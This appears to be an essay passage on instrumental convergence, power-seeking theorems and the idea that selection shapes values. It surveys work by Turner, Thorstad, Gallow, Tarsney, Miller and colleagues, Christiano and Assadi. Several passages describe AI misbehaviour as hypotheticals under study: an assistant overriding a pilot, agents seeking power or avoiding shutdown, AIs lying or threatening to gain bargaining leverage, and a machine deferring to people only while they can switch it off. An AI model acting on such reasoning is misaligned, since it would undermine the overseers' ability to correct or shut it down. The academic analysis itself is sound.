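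| Region | Standard method | With inherited fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

Accounting for inherited fertility raised the predicted world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. In an earlier model, from *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population*, fertility also usually recovered to above replacement level within a few generations.

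Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection is under way. Collins and Page cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings had 15.1 per cent of the children born to the group by the end of 1994. But the Danes were only in their mid-twenties by then, so the figure may partly reflect how early people from large families started having children.

So far, culture has changed faster than selection can. The world's birth rate in 2024 was already almost as low as Collins and Page expected it to be in 2100. This doesn't refute their model, because selection takes generations and the recent fall took about a decade. They warned that cultural change could make fertility recover faster or slower than they predicted. They also described another model, by Kolk and two colleagues, in which people copy a low-fertility way of life from role models outside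 the family. Birth rates fall quickly at first, but people who prefer large families despite these role models gradually become a bigger share of the population, and the rate recovers. If new ways of life with even fewer children keep appearing, they could delay the recovery for a very long time.

Even a full recovery would not mean that people had begun to value fitness. Collins and Page took no position on which inherited traits lead to larger families. Those traits might include a love of babies, but also carelessness about contraception, which few people would call a moral improvement.

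### The Amish and the Haredim

One of Tyler's opponents mentioned two fast-growing religious groups, the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). The Amish population of North America grew from perhaps 6,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. Israel's Haredi population grew from about 750,000 in 2009 to nearly 1.4 million in 2024, and Haredi women there have more than six children on average.

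A group like this grows only if enough of its children stay. If each woman has *n* children and a share *r* of them remain in the group, each generation is about *nr*/2 times as large as the one before, ignoring early deaths and converts. Amish women have about six or more children, and roughly 85 per cent of those children join the church. With *n* = 6 and *r* = 0.85, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the last. If generations are 27 years apart, the population doubles every 20 years, which is close to the actual rate since 1900. If only a third of the children stayed, the group would stop growing even with six children per woman.

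At the same rate, there would be more than 100 million Amish in about 160 years. That forecast assumes they will keep living much as they do now, but other groups have changed. The Hutterites, whom Bostrom cited for having nine children per woman, now have considerably smaller families. The Amish are also pacifists who depend on their neighbours for defence. They may find it harder to avoid outside influence as farmland becomes scarce and more of them take other jobs.

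These groups still show that a moral code can greatly increase fitness without having it as a goal. Amish parents see children as a blessing from God, and most would reject the idea that they are competing to spread their genes.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the gap between modern values and fitness is a sign that cultural evolution has broken down. In his 2024 *Quillette* essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, he argued that the world once had many small peasant cultures, which often suffered famine, disease and war. A culture with harmful customs was likely to shrink or lose members to its neighbours. There are now far fewer distinct cultures, and wealth and peace let harmful customs last longer. Norms also change faster, so Hanson expects them to drift away from what helps a culture survive. He sees low birth rates as the clearest symptom.

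He doesn't think selection has stopped everywhere. Companies can try different products and methods, and the bad ones fail quickly. But a company cannot easily experiment with norms that its whole society shares, such as when people should marry or how long they should spend in education. Testing those norms takes many separate societies.

One difficulty for this theory is that random drift should have led some societies towards larger families, but birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. The decline looks more like a shared response to contraception, schooling and city life. Hanson could reply that societies now copy one another so much that they drift together, but then it is hard to tell drift from a shared response to new conditions.

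Another objection, suggested by Collins and Page's work, is that selection can continue without competition between societies, because some families have more children than others even in a single worldwide culture. Whether this is enough depends on whether families can pass on their preferences faster than the surrounding culture changes them.

One can also accept Hanson's account without regretting the drift. He calls a norm maladaptive when it is bad for the survival of the culture that holds it, and some such norms may be worth having. Some demographers argue that people exaggerate the harm done by low birth rates, which often accompany welcome social changes. A woman who becomes a surgeon instead of having a fifth child may lower her fitness and still live a better life. Hanson's best answer is that a society can't protect women's freedom for long if its population keeps shrinking while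 groups that reject this freedom keep growing.

That answer works only because human morality already differs from maximising fitness. If valuing a woman's freedom to have no children were just a way of pursuing fitness, selection would not threaten it. The 2011 commenter was therefore right about the difference, but people can hold a value sincerely and still fail to pass it on. Hanson expects insular, fertile groups to predominate in the future for this reason. If the commenter's attitude to having children runs in families, through genes or upbringing, it will tend to become rarer unless people from families with more children keep adopting it.

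## Whether shared means amount to shared values

The evidence about family size counts against Cannell's remark that people value evolution in and of itself, but not against his other explanation, that long planning horizons lead all agents to the same strategy. That explanation doesn't depend on whether people today want many children. It works only if agents who look far enough ahead act alike whatever they want, and if acting alike amounts to having a morality in common.

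### How patient must an agent be?

Ada and Ben, whose stocks doubled at each step, saved everything until the end because they cared as much about a distant benefit as about an immediate one. Suppose Clara has the same kind of stock but a discount factor of γ, and each unit she spends is worth as much to her as the last (economists call this linear utility). A unit is worth 1 to her if she spends it now and 2γ if she saves it for one step, because it will have become 2 units. She therefore saves if 2γ is more than 1 and spends if it is less. If γ is 0.4, a unit saved for one step is worth 0.8 to her now and a unit saved for ten steps about 0.11, so she spends everything at once, however far ahead she can see.

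Intelligence may help an agent foresee the distant future, but the agent must also care about it. Cannell could reply that spendthrifts like Clara soon own nothing, so the patient will own nearly everything. That prediction about who will be left may be right, but it gives Clara no reason to save.

Even a perfectly patient agent may spend some of its resources before the last step. Dora doesn't discount the future, but her utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of what she spends in a step adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from one loaf to two is as good as going from 100 to 200. If she has a stock of x and N steps left, her best plan is to spend x/N now. If she spends c, spending slightly more would add satisfaction at a rate of 1/c. It would also shrink her savings, x − c, and her spending at each of the N − 1 later steps in proportion, reducing her later satisfaction at a rate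 of (N − 1)/(x − c). The two rates are equal when c is x/N. The table compares three owners who each start with one unit and have ten chances to spend.

| Owner | Spends at step 1 | Spends at step 5 | Spends at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (discount factor 0.4, linear utility) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dora (no discounting, logarithmic utility) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 51.2 |
| Ada (no discounting, linear utility) | 0 | 0 | 512 |

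Dora behaves more like Ada as her horizon grows. With 1,000 steps left, she saves 99.9 per cent of her stock, so Cannell is nearly right about her. But if she discounted the future even slightly, with a factor of 0.99, she would spend at least 1 per cent of her stock at every step, and anyone watching could see what she spent it on.

### Why an infinite horizon leaves no best plan

Cannell originally made his claim about minds that plan infinitely far ahead. If Ada had no last step, she could plan to hire her choir at step 10 with 512 units, but waiting until step 11 would give her 1,024. Whatever step she chooses, the next one is better. Yet if she always waits, nobody ever sings, which is the worst result. So even a perfectly rational Ada has no best plan. Clara would have the same problem with a discount factor of 0.6, because each step of waiting would multiply the value of her stock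 by 1.2.

Something similar can happen to a machine. A commenter on Cannell's essay about empowerment described a simulated moon landing in which an assistant program helped the pilot while trying to keep the pilot's options open. When researchers gave those options too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have reduced them. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his idea. A real lander that runs out of fuel will crash, whereas a crew that lands safely has years of choices ahead. That is a good reason to land, but the same question arises at the next choice, because an agent that valued only its options would never do anything for its own sake.

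Physical limits prevent any stock of resources from doubling for ever. If colonists spread at the speed of light, the resources within their reach grow at most with the cube of the elapsed time, t. An agent with linear utility and a yearly discount factor of 0.99 would do best to stop expanding and spend everything after about 300 years, when t³ × 0.99ᵗ is greatest. With a factor of 0.999, it would do best to wait about 3,000 years. Two agents with the same goal could therefore behave differently for 2,700 years because one was slightly more patient. An agent that didn't discount at all would still have no best time to stop.

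### Goals that expansion would defeat

Some goals give even a patient agent reason not to expand. A machine whose goal was to keep one valley exactly as it is would not mine it, though it might gather weapons elsewhere to defend it. A machine whose goal was to keep the stars untouched would have to be much more careful, since using them to gain power would destroy what it was protecting. Tyler's machine, built to switch itself off in 2100, might collect whatever it could use before then, but would have no reason to send probes that could not return in time.

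Cannell can accept these exceptions, since he claimed in his later essay only that almost all reasonable goals lead to the same path. But to say "almost all", he needs a way to count goals.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Alexander Turner and his colleagues published the best-known attempt to count how many goals favour the same means in 2021. In a small example of the idea, a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a room where it can settle by the window or by the fire. It is rewarded only for where it ends up, and the rewards for shutdown, the window and the fire are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of these, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other four, so twice as many assignments favour going right.

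Turner and his colleagues generalised this count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition of the power an agent has in state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by following its best plan from s. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is an agent's ability to get what it wants, averaged over the things it might want.

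Suppose the futures open to the agent from one state include a copy of those open from another, once we relabel some of the places. Turner and his colleagues proved that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as do the reverse. They also proved that if two moves lead into separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach, and the first region offers a copy of everything the second does, at least as many rearrangements favour the first move as favour the second. Shutdown usually offers only one future, so it tends to have fewer rearrangements in its favour than staying on does.

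The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and an agent that always follows its best plan. It also assumes that the agent wants only to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, where each reward depends on the state the agent is in. Turner and his colleagues also conjectured that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they gave little argument for this.

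He also objects to the counting itself. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. A defender of the theorem could accept that most agents would go there, but then they would be easy to make safe. Or she could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would choose. This is a serious problem for Cannell too, because "almost all goals" has no definite meaning until someone decides how finely to divide up the world.

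Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. If my neighbour loves her garden above everything, I can't conclude that she will move abroad from the fact that most rearrangements of her preferences would favour it. Counting rearrangements is informative only if the process that produces agents is about as likely to give them one arrangement as another.

### Agents with random desires

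Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that assumption and still finds less convergence than Cannell's argument needs. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we should treat as a random draw from all possible desires. He counts a means as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked among her options at random, which is a low standard. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

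This is partly because a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would delay the milk. One might reply that a superintelligence would sacrifice very little by doing these things. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so we can't say how much Sia would sacrifice without assuming something about her desires.

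Even Sia's bias towards keeping her desires has exceptions. Suppose she wants only to press the button on her left as many times as possible, but pressing it will make her want only to press the one on her right. Pressing that one will make her want to press the left-hand one again. She can keep her present goal only by never pressing the left-hand button, so she has to let the goal change in order to achieve it.

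Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because the goal is gone by the time the means are missing. This seems right about goals that fade. It is less convincing about a novelist who wants to finish her book and knowingly takes a pill that will stop her from caring about it, since she still has the goal when she swallows the pill. If the argument holds even for her, preserving one's goals is not among the means that far-sighted agents share.

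There is also some doubt about what makes something a means to a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that reasoning like Bostrom's requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither probabilistic accounts nor accounts based on fit support a dangerous kind of convergence. On a probabilistic account, for example, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would, so the result depends on which alternative we choose. Hoarding steel may promote making paperclips compared with doing nothing, but not compared with running the factory.

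### When power is attractive to almost everyone

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he describes an agent's position as the set of lotteries the agent could bring about, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position also gives the agent more control over every outcome, the agent will almost certainly choose it, whatever its goals.

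Most real choices involve a trade-off, however, and then the answer can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose a restaurant serves one of four dishes at random. A diner may either remove one dish from the list or choose a favourite, which is then served half the time, while each of the other three is served one time in six. The table shows how likely each of two diners is to get something they like.

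| Diner | Strikes off one dish | Picks a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one dish | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one dish | 33% | 50% |

The easily pleased diner should rule out a dish, while the fussy one should pick a favourite, so no ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know almost nothing about.

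Tarsney's account does support Cannell in one important case. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises its expected satisfaction, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So agents with a real chance of controlling everything have strong reason to act alike, unless they expect to do very well without such control or would have to give up too much to get it. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a crowded world like ours, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

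An agent may not seek all the power that would serve its goals. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cannell's argument works best for agents that care only about one distant result. A person who cares about many things, some of them close at hand, has reasons to stop seeking power long before she controls the galaxy.

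### Wanting the same thing for opposed ends

Even if all far-sighted agents pursued the same means, they would not want one another to succeed, as Carl objected to Roko. Two agents with opposed goals might each prefer that both be weak rather than face a strong opponent. Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he and the emperor Charles V agreed perfectly, because both wanted Milan. They shared an aim and even a strategy, and they fought several wars over Milan.

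Roko replied that he meant each agent considered in isolation. This makes his claim about shared means more plausible, but an agent in isolation has nobody to treat well or badly. People want a morality partly to settle what should happen when their interests conflict, but under the rule "acquire resources", each of two rivals should take whatever the other wants.

Power does not always set agents against each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza without conflict. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. A defender of Roko could say that the shared strategy would then include bargaining and keeping promises. It might, but as with any cooperation, the reasons for it would depend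 on the parties needing or fearing each other.

In Cannell's board game, the machines act alike until one wins and can arrange the pieces as it likes. If the pieces were people, they would care a great deal about which machine had won, and would learn little from hearing that both had played the same strong moves. They might also care about having been sacrificed during the game.

The final difference grows the longer Ada and Ben behave identically, because the stock that will go to either Ada's choir or Ben's football ground keeps doubling. So when far-sighted agents have more reason to delay pursuing their terminal values, those values matter more to everyone who will live with the results.

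One of Cannell's critics made a similar point about empowerment, arguing that the values that depart furthest from it determine whether the future contains paperclips or a varied and happy civilisation. Cannell replied that such values nearly all concern sex, and that the pursuit of empowerment accounts for the rest. This seems to leave out a lot. Parents give up money, sleep and freedom for their children, and people want to avoid pain even when the pain would not make them less powerful.

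### Yudkowsky on hidden frameworks

Roko had hoped that an instrumental value would deserve to become a terminal one if nearly every agent shared it. Yudkowsky argued that when Roko found this persuasive, he was relying on a moral framework without noticing it.

Yudkowsky began by denying that any action is strictly universal. A mind could exist whose only goal is to avoid pressing a green button, whatever the button does. If we decided how much weight to give each possible mind, we could probably find actions that a large majority would take, such as pressing a button that supplied free energy. Yudkowsky also suspected Roko of choosing examples because they were appealing. Roko proposed creativity as a universal value but not driving a car, although almost any agent finds travel useful.

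Yudkowsky granted that "How many agents do this?" has the same answer whoever asks it, once we have fixed the weights and defined the action, but so do many other questions. He had invented creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the right size, which for them means a prime number. If someone shows them that 91 is 7 times 13, they will see that a heap of 91 is wrong. Their arithmetic is objective. Roko would ask why anyone should care whether a heap is prime, but he had not thought to ask the same about whether a goal is popular. A paperclip maximiser could agree that most agents find travel useful and still see no reason to value travel for its own sake.

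Yudkowsky thought the appeal of universality came from a human instinct that a valid argument should persuade everybody. He did not object to using human instincts in moral thinking, but he saw no reason to accept this one while excluding the instincts that lead us to value health, knowledge and happiness.

His argument does not show that it is bad to value universality. Someone who has considered all this may still want values that most agents share, much as one might want to speak a widely spoken language. But she can't use universality as a neutral starting point for correcting everyone else.

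### Can intelligence change what an agent wants?

Shared means would matter less if terminal values also converged. The usual reason to doubt this is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) allows for some exceptions in *The Superintelligent Will*. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

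Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to defend than it may look. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be excellent at planning and would schedule all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at getting what it wants and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

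So the thesis allows for a morality that all fully rational agents would reach. It denies only that skill in reaching goals is enough to lead an agent to it. Whether such skill is enough matters more for predicting what a powerful machine will do than whether such a morality exists, because a machine can be very effective without being rational in Parfit's sense.

Land would reply that minds devoted to improving their own intelligence will outcompete the others, and that the distinction between means and ends will then disappear. Even if he is right about which minds survive, each will want its own intelligence to grow. Two of them at the same star would both want its energy, just as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan.

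Jessica Taylor's 2024 essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* takes a position between Land's and Bostrom's. She argues that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor determined by it. An agent has to understand its goals in terms of its picture of the world, and learning more can change that picture so much that the old goals no longer make sense. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants to send as many souls as possible to heaven and then discovers that heaven does not exist.

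This does limit which goals a very intelligent agent can keep, and it fits Cannell's example of the priest who loses his faith. But learning can eliminate goals that rest on mistakes and still leave many others. Discovering that there is no heaven doesn't determine what the agent will want next. It might decide to make people happy while they are alive, get them to believe in heaven, or build one.

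### Agents that rewrite their goals to bargain

Miller and colleagues give a different reason why goals might converge. An agent can sometimes achieve more of its current goals by changing them. Suppose an AI would benefit from Alice's help and promises her a reward for it. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can see this in advance, so she refuses. If the AI could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking promises, she would help, and the AI would be better off even by its old goals.

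An agent may have reason to adopt new goals rather than keep its old ones and act as if they had changed. Other agents may be able to inspect its goals, for example by reading its code, and may treat it differently depending on what they find. Bostrom allowed for such cases. He also noted that an agent might drop a goal because it took up too much storage, or might want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.

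Miller and colleagues use these cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version holds that for more or less any level of intelligence and any goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. The strong version holds that it could have both in any environment. They accept the weak version but reject the strong one because an agent among powerful neighbours has reason to change its goals, and how it changes them depends on how well it understands bargaining.

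They expect the most change where many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, all have the same technology, a small disadvantage is fatal, and nobody can organise a truce. An AI looking for an ally will prefer one that gives 51 per cent of its concern to not betraying friends over one that gives 50 per cent. To survive, each AI must therefore give up slightly more of its original goal than its rivals, until almost none of it is left. The AIs might then all have nearly the same goals and pursue them for their own sake, as terminal values.

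Of the replies considered here, this one comes closest to supporting Cannell's claim, because the agents would end up sharing more than a strategy. But Miller and colleagues stress that it is only a possibility. The best goal may depend on what everyone else wants. For example, if aggressive agents do well against passive ones but ruin each other, a stable population will contain some of both. Convergence could also undermine itself, since agents with similar values may find it easier to arrange a truce, which would remove the pressure that made them similar.

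The shared values also wouldn't necessarily look like a morality. The same pressures favour agents that can make credible threats. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would get nothing. Complete honesty might not survive either. Suppose an AI is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who knows it is strong will leave it alone. If the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AI will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker will stay uncertain and only raid the fields, which may be much better for the AI on average.

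Bargaining can also lead an agent far from its original goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a machine that wants thumbtacks, and they agree to value the two things equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so both agree. The first machine ends up hating paperclips after two changes that each looked like an improvement at the time. It could have prevented this by making the first change on the condition that it would never accept another that was worse by its original standard. But the values of an agent that protects its old goals this way converge less with those of others, and its allies have less reason to trust it.

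Such changes also depend on who has power during the bargaining. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximiser gives weight to its programmers' wishes, and later to human flourishing, because people could otherwise switch it off. An AI already far more powerful than any other agent would have had no such reason to change.

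## Whether selection will decide the values of the far future

Bargaining can bring values closer together by giving agents a reason to change them, but selection can do so without changing anyone's mind. For example, the settlers who want to fill every valley may leave the most descendants. The outcome then depends on which values selection favours in the long run, and whether it continues long enough to determine which values prevail.

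### Christiano on patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that evolution does not favour self-interest as such, so prolonged competition need not leave only selfish agents. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she starts making people happy at once while he expands, he will take whatever she leaves and end up with nearly everything. She will therefore gather resources too, or join with others to stop him, and spend her share on happiness later. This is another example of instrumental convergence.

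History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gave two explanations. First, animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They multiply because of short-sighted drives, and organisations that value growth for its own sake have likewise outgrown those that would have to recognise it as a means to something else. Second, people can't copy their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose opinions gradually replace the founder's. Machines that could plan far ahead and fix the values of their successors would have neither limitation.

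Christiano concluded that natural selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the government of the next century will work to shape it while others try to win this year's dispute. Desires about one's own near future would gradually lose influence. He expected the long-term wishes that remained to be mostly altruistic, partly because people judge more generously when they think about the distant future. He guessed that, by his own standards, a future based on everyone's long-term values after successful bargaining might be 10 times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

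A small calculation supports his claim about patience. Suppose everyone can earn 3 per cent per period on what they own. Patient agents reinvest all of it, while the others spend a third of their earnings as they go, so their wealth grows by only 2 per cent. If the patient start with 1 per cent of all wealth, their holdings must go from 1/99 of the others' holdings to an equal amount. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each period, so this takes

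ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471 periods.

After another 471 periods, the patient group owns 99 per cent. The spenders have less and less say in what happens, even though their wealth grew more than 11,000-fold in the first 471 periods.

The calculation gives no such support to his claim about altruism. Suppose nine tenths of the patient agents' wealth belongs to people who want to build temples one day, and a tenth to people who want to relieve suffering. Both groups reinvest everything, so their wealth grows at the same 3 per cent, and barring accidents they will still hold nine tenths and one tenth of the total after a million periods. Selection removes the impatient but does not favour either purpose, so which one prevails depends on who was patient at the start.

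### The cost of a purpose

The two patient groups grow equally fast only if neither group's purpose slows it. In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, estimated how much a concern for welfare would slow a civilisation spreading through space. He compared "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, with "Locusts", who want only to spread as fast as possible. Both would send out machines that build more machines at each star they reach.

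Such a machine would need an enormous store of information to navigate and manufacture. An instruction to create happy lives once the expansion was over might add one part in a billion to that store, and the store might be a tiny part of the machine. Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow travel by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

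If space were unlimited, even this handicap would eventually matter, because the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition for space will end, and a trillionth matters little before then. In the growth example, if a purpose reduced a 3 per cent growth rate by a trillionth of that rate, a rival without that purpose would need about 160 trillion periods to go from a 1 per cent share to half.

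Shulman's figures are illustrations, since nobody has designed such a machine, but the main idea is plausible, and it shows how some of Bostrom's gloomier scenarios might not happen. His eudaemonic agents lose ground because they insist on leading conscious, enjoyable lives during the competition, whereas the Eudaimonians put nearly all of this off until the competition is over. This would do little for anyone who lives during the competition, which could last billions of years. And if attackers can seize settled star systems, the Eudaimonians may never reach a point where it is safe to stop spending their resources on weapons.

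### Hanson on minds that want descendants

Hanson thinks that selection will shape terminal values. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicted that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they "simply value more descendants". He argued that a mind facing many changing environments would do better with this one abstract goal than with the mess of desires people have now, because it could work out what to do in each environment. He expects this of machines as well as living things, and of whole communities if they reproduce as units. He thinks that even if a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at winning its approval.

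Hanson's forecast goes further than his premises support. He starts from the idea that evolved creatures act *as if* they wanted as many descendants as possible. But a patient agent that wanted descendants only so that they could one day build temples would act the same way, and selection depends on how agents act. Hanson could correctly reply that the temple-builders will fall behind their competitors once they start building, but if Shulman is right, they can wait until building no longer puts them at a disadvantage.

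A better reply on Hanson's behalf is that a purpose that never affects what an agent does has nothing to protect it from copying errors. If an error changed the purpose from building temples to making paperclips, the altered line would grow just as fast as the original, so the original purpose could decay over many generations. Shulman, like Bostrom, thought that computers could largely prevent such errors by checking their copies, but checking copies would not stop an agent from changing its mind as it learned.

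Hanson later added that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some, maximising reproduction might also serve other values. He doubted that anyone could easily maintain the conditions for this over long periods. A commenter on Christiano's essay worried that planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive among less orderly minds. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

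### Crawford's three objections

In *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), Neil Crawford divided Christiano's argument into three premises and challenged all of them. The first is that the people who care most about the future, whom he calls longtermists, will have the most influence over it. The second is that their values are close to Christiano's. The third is that if the first two are true, the future will be good by Christiano's standards.

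His objection to the second premise is that fanatics can care about the distant future too. Nazis and religious extremists have had firm ideas of how the world should be and have taken their chances to bring it about. Crawford modelled the spread of such groups with the replicator equation,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone. A group's share therefore grows whenever it spreads faster than average. In one of his examples, longtermists who share Christiano's values spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The table shows what the equation then implies.

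| Period | Longtermists with Christiano's values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.1% |

Christiano's allies do well while most of their rivals are impatient. Their share peaks at about 20 per cent around period 8, and then the fanatics overwhelm them.

Crawford invented these rates, and he concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever. In another of his examples, moderate longtermists outgrow ten fanatical groups, even though at every moment one of the ten is spreading faster than they are, because each fanatical group does so badly between its bursts of growth. Crawford also considers whether moderates have more influence per person because they judge evidence better and compromise more readily. They might, but fanatics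 recruit well in frightening times and are more willing to seize power by force.

The example of the fanatics gives a reason not to expect patient people to be kind. Selection may still favour patience, since the fanatics are patient too. Christiano's optimism rests on his impression of what people want for the distant future, and he admitted that this impression came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

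Crawford objects to the first premise because people who care about the future may hesitate to do anything drastic. They know how much could go wrong, and that they might come to reject their present values. Someone with short-term aims may have no such doubts and may reshape a country's institutions to suit herself. Christiano could reply that a thousand years of efficient selection will reduce the influence of people like her. But one irreversible decision made early could prevent that selection from taking place.

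As for the third premise, well-meaning people could fail even with complete control. They might build a powerful AI that did not share their values, or one that preserved values they would have given up after more thought. They might also fight a disastrous war with another civilisation.

### Three ways to end the competition

All these forecasts assume that competition will continue. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what could stop it. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad.

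His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same amount of land, so their societies were larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Most people would probably have rejected this result, but nobody in the Stone Age was able to decide it.

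Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defence so strong that a group can safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who gives each of these a probability of one half gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to put all three at about a fifth or less, or give one or two of them a very low probability. Assadi offers no estimate, and these figures leave aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. He argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs some very confident beliefs about the future.

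A world government is the clearest example of a singleton. It could forbid practices that give one group an advantage but that people don't want to see spread. Assadi thinks it might arise by agreement or by conquest, perhaps after one country's economy suddenly outgrew the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A country that started at 15 per cent and grew relative to its rivals by the same factor would end up with about three quarters, though Assadi suggests 95 per cent.

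A singleton could go further and bring about value lock-in, in which one set of values prevails for a very long time and nothing can displace it. Past rulers could not achieve this because they died, their successors disagreed with them, and their written instructions did not fully convey what they meant. An AI capable of almost all human work need not age. Its makers could protect its goals with error-correcting codes, keep copies in many places, and restore an earlier version if its goals drifted. Whoever chose those goals would determine which values prevailed for as long as the machines stayed in charge.

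Nobody knows how long that would be. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. A machine that has drifted can be reset only if a person or another machine that has not drifted detects the change. A singleton would also face a rival if it met another civilisation, which may have been competing all along.

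Hanson gives this last reason for thinking a halt to evolution would be temporary, and he fears that a civilisation that stopped changing would slowly decay. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears instead that a totalitarian world state would be unusually stable, since it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Both could be right, because a bad government can decay for a very long time if nobody can replace it.

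Separate powers can sometimes restrain competition without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along by one place each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They enforced the rules themselves, which was easier because they could see anyone who cheated.

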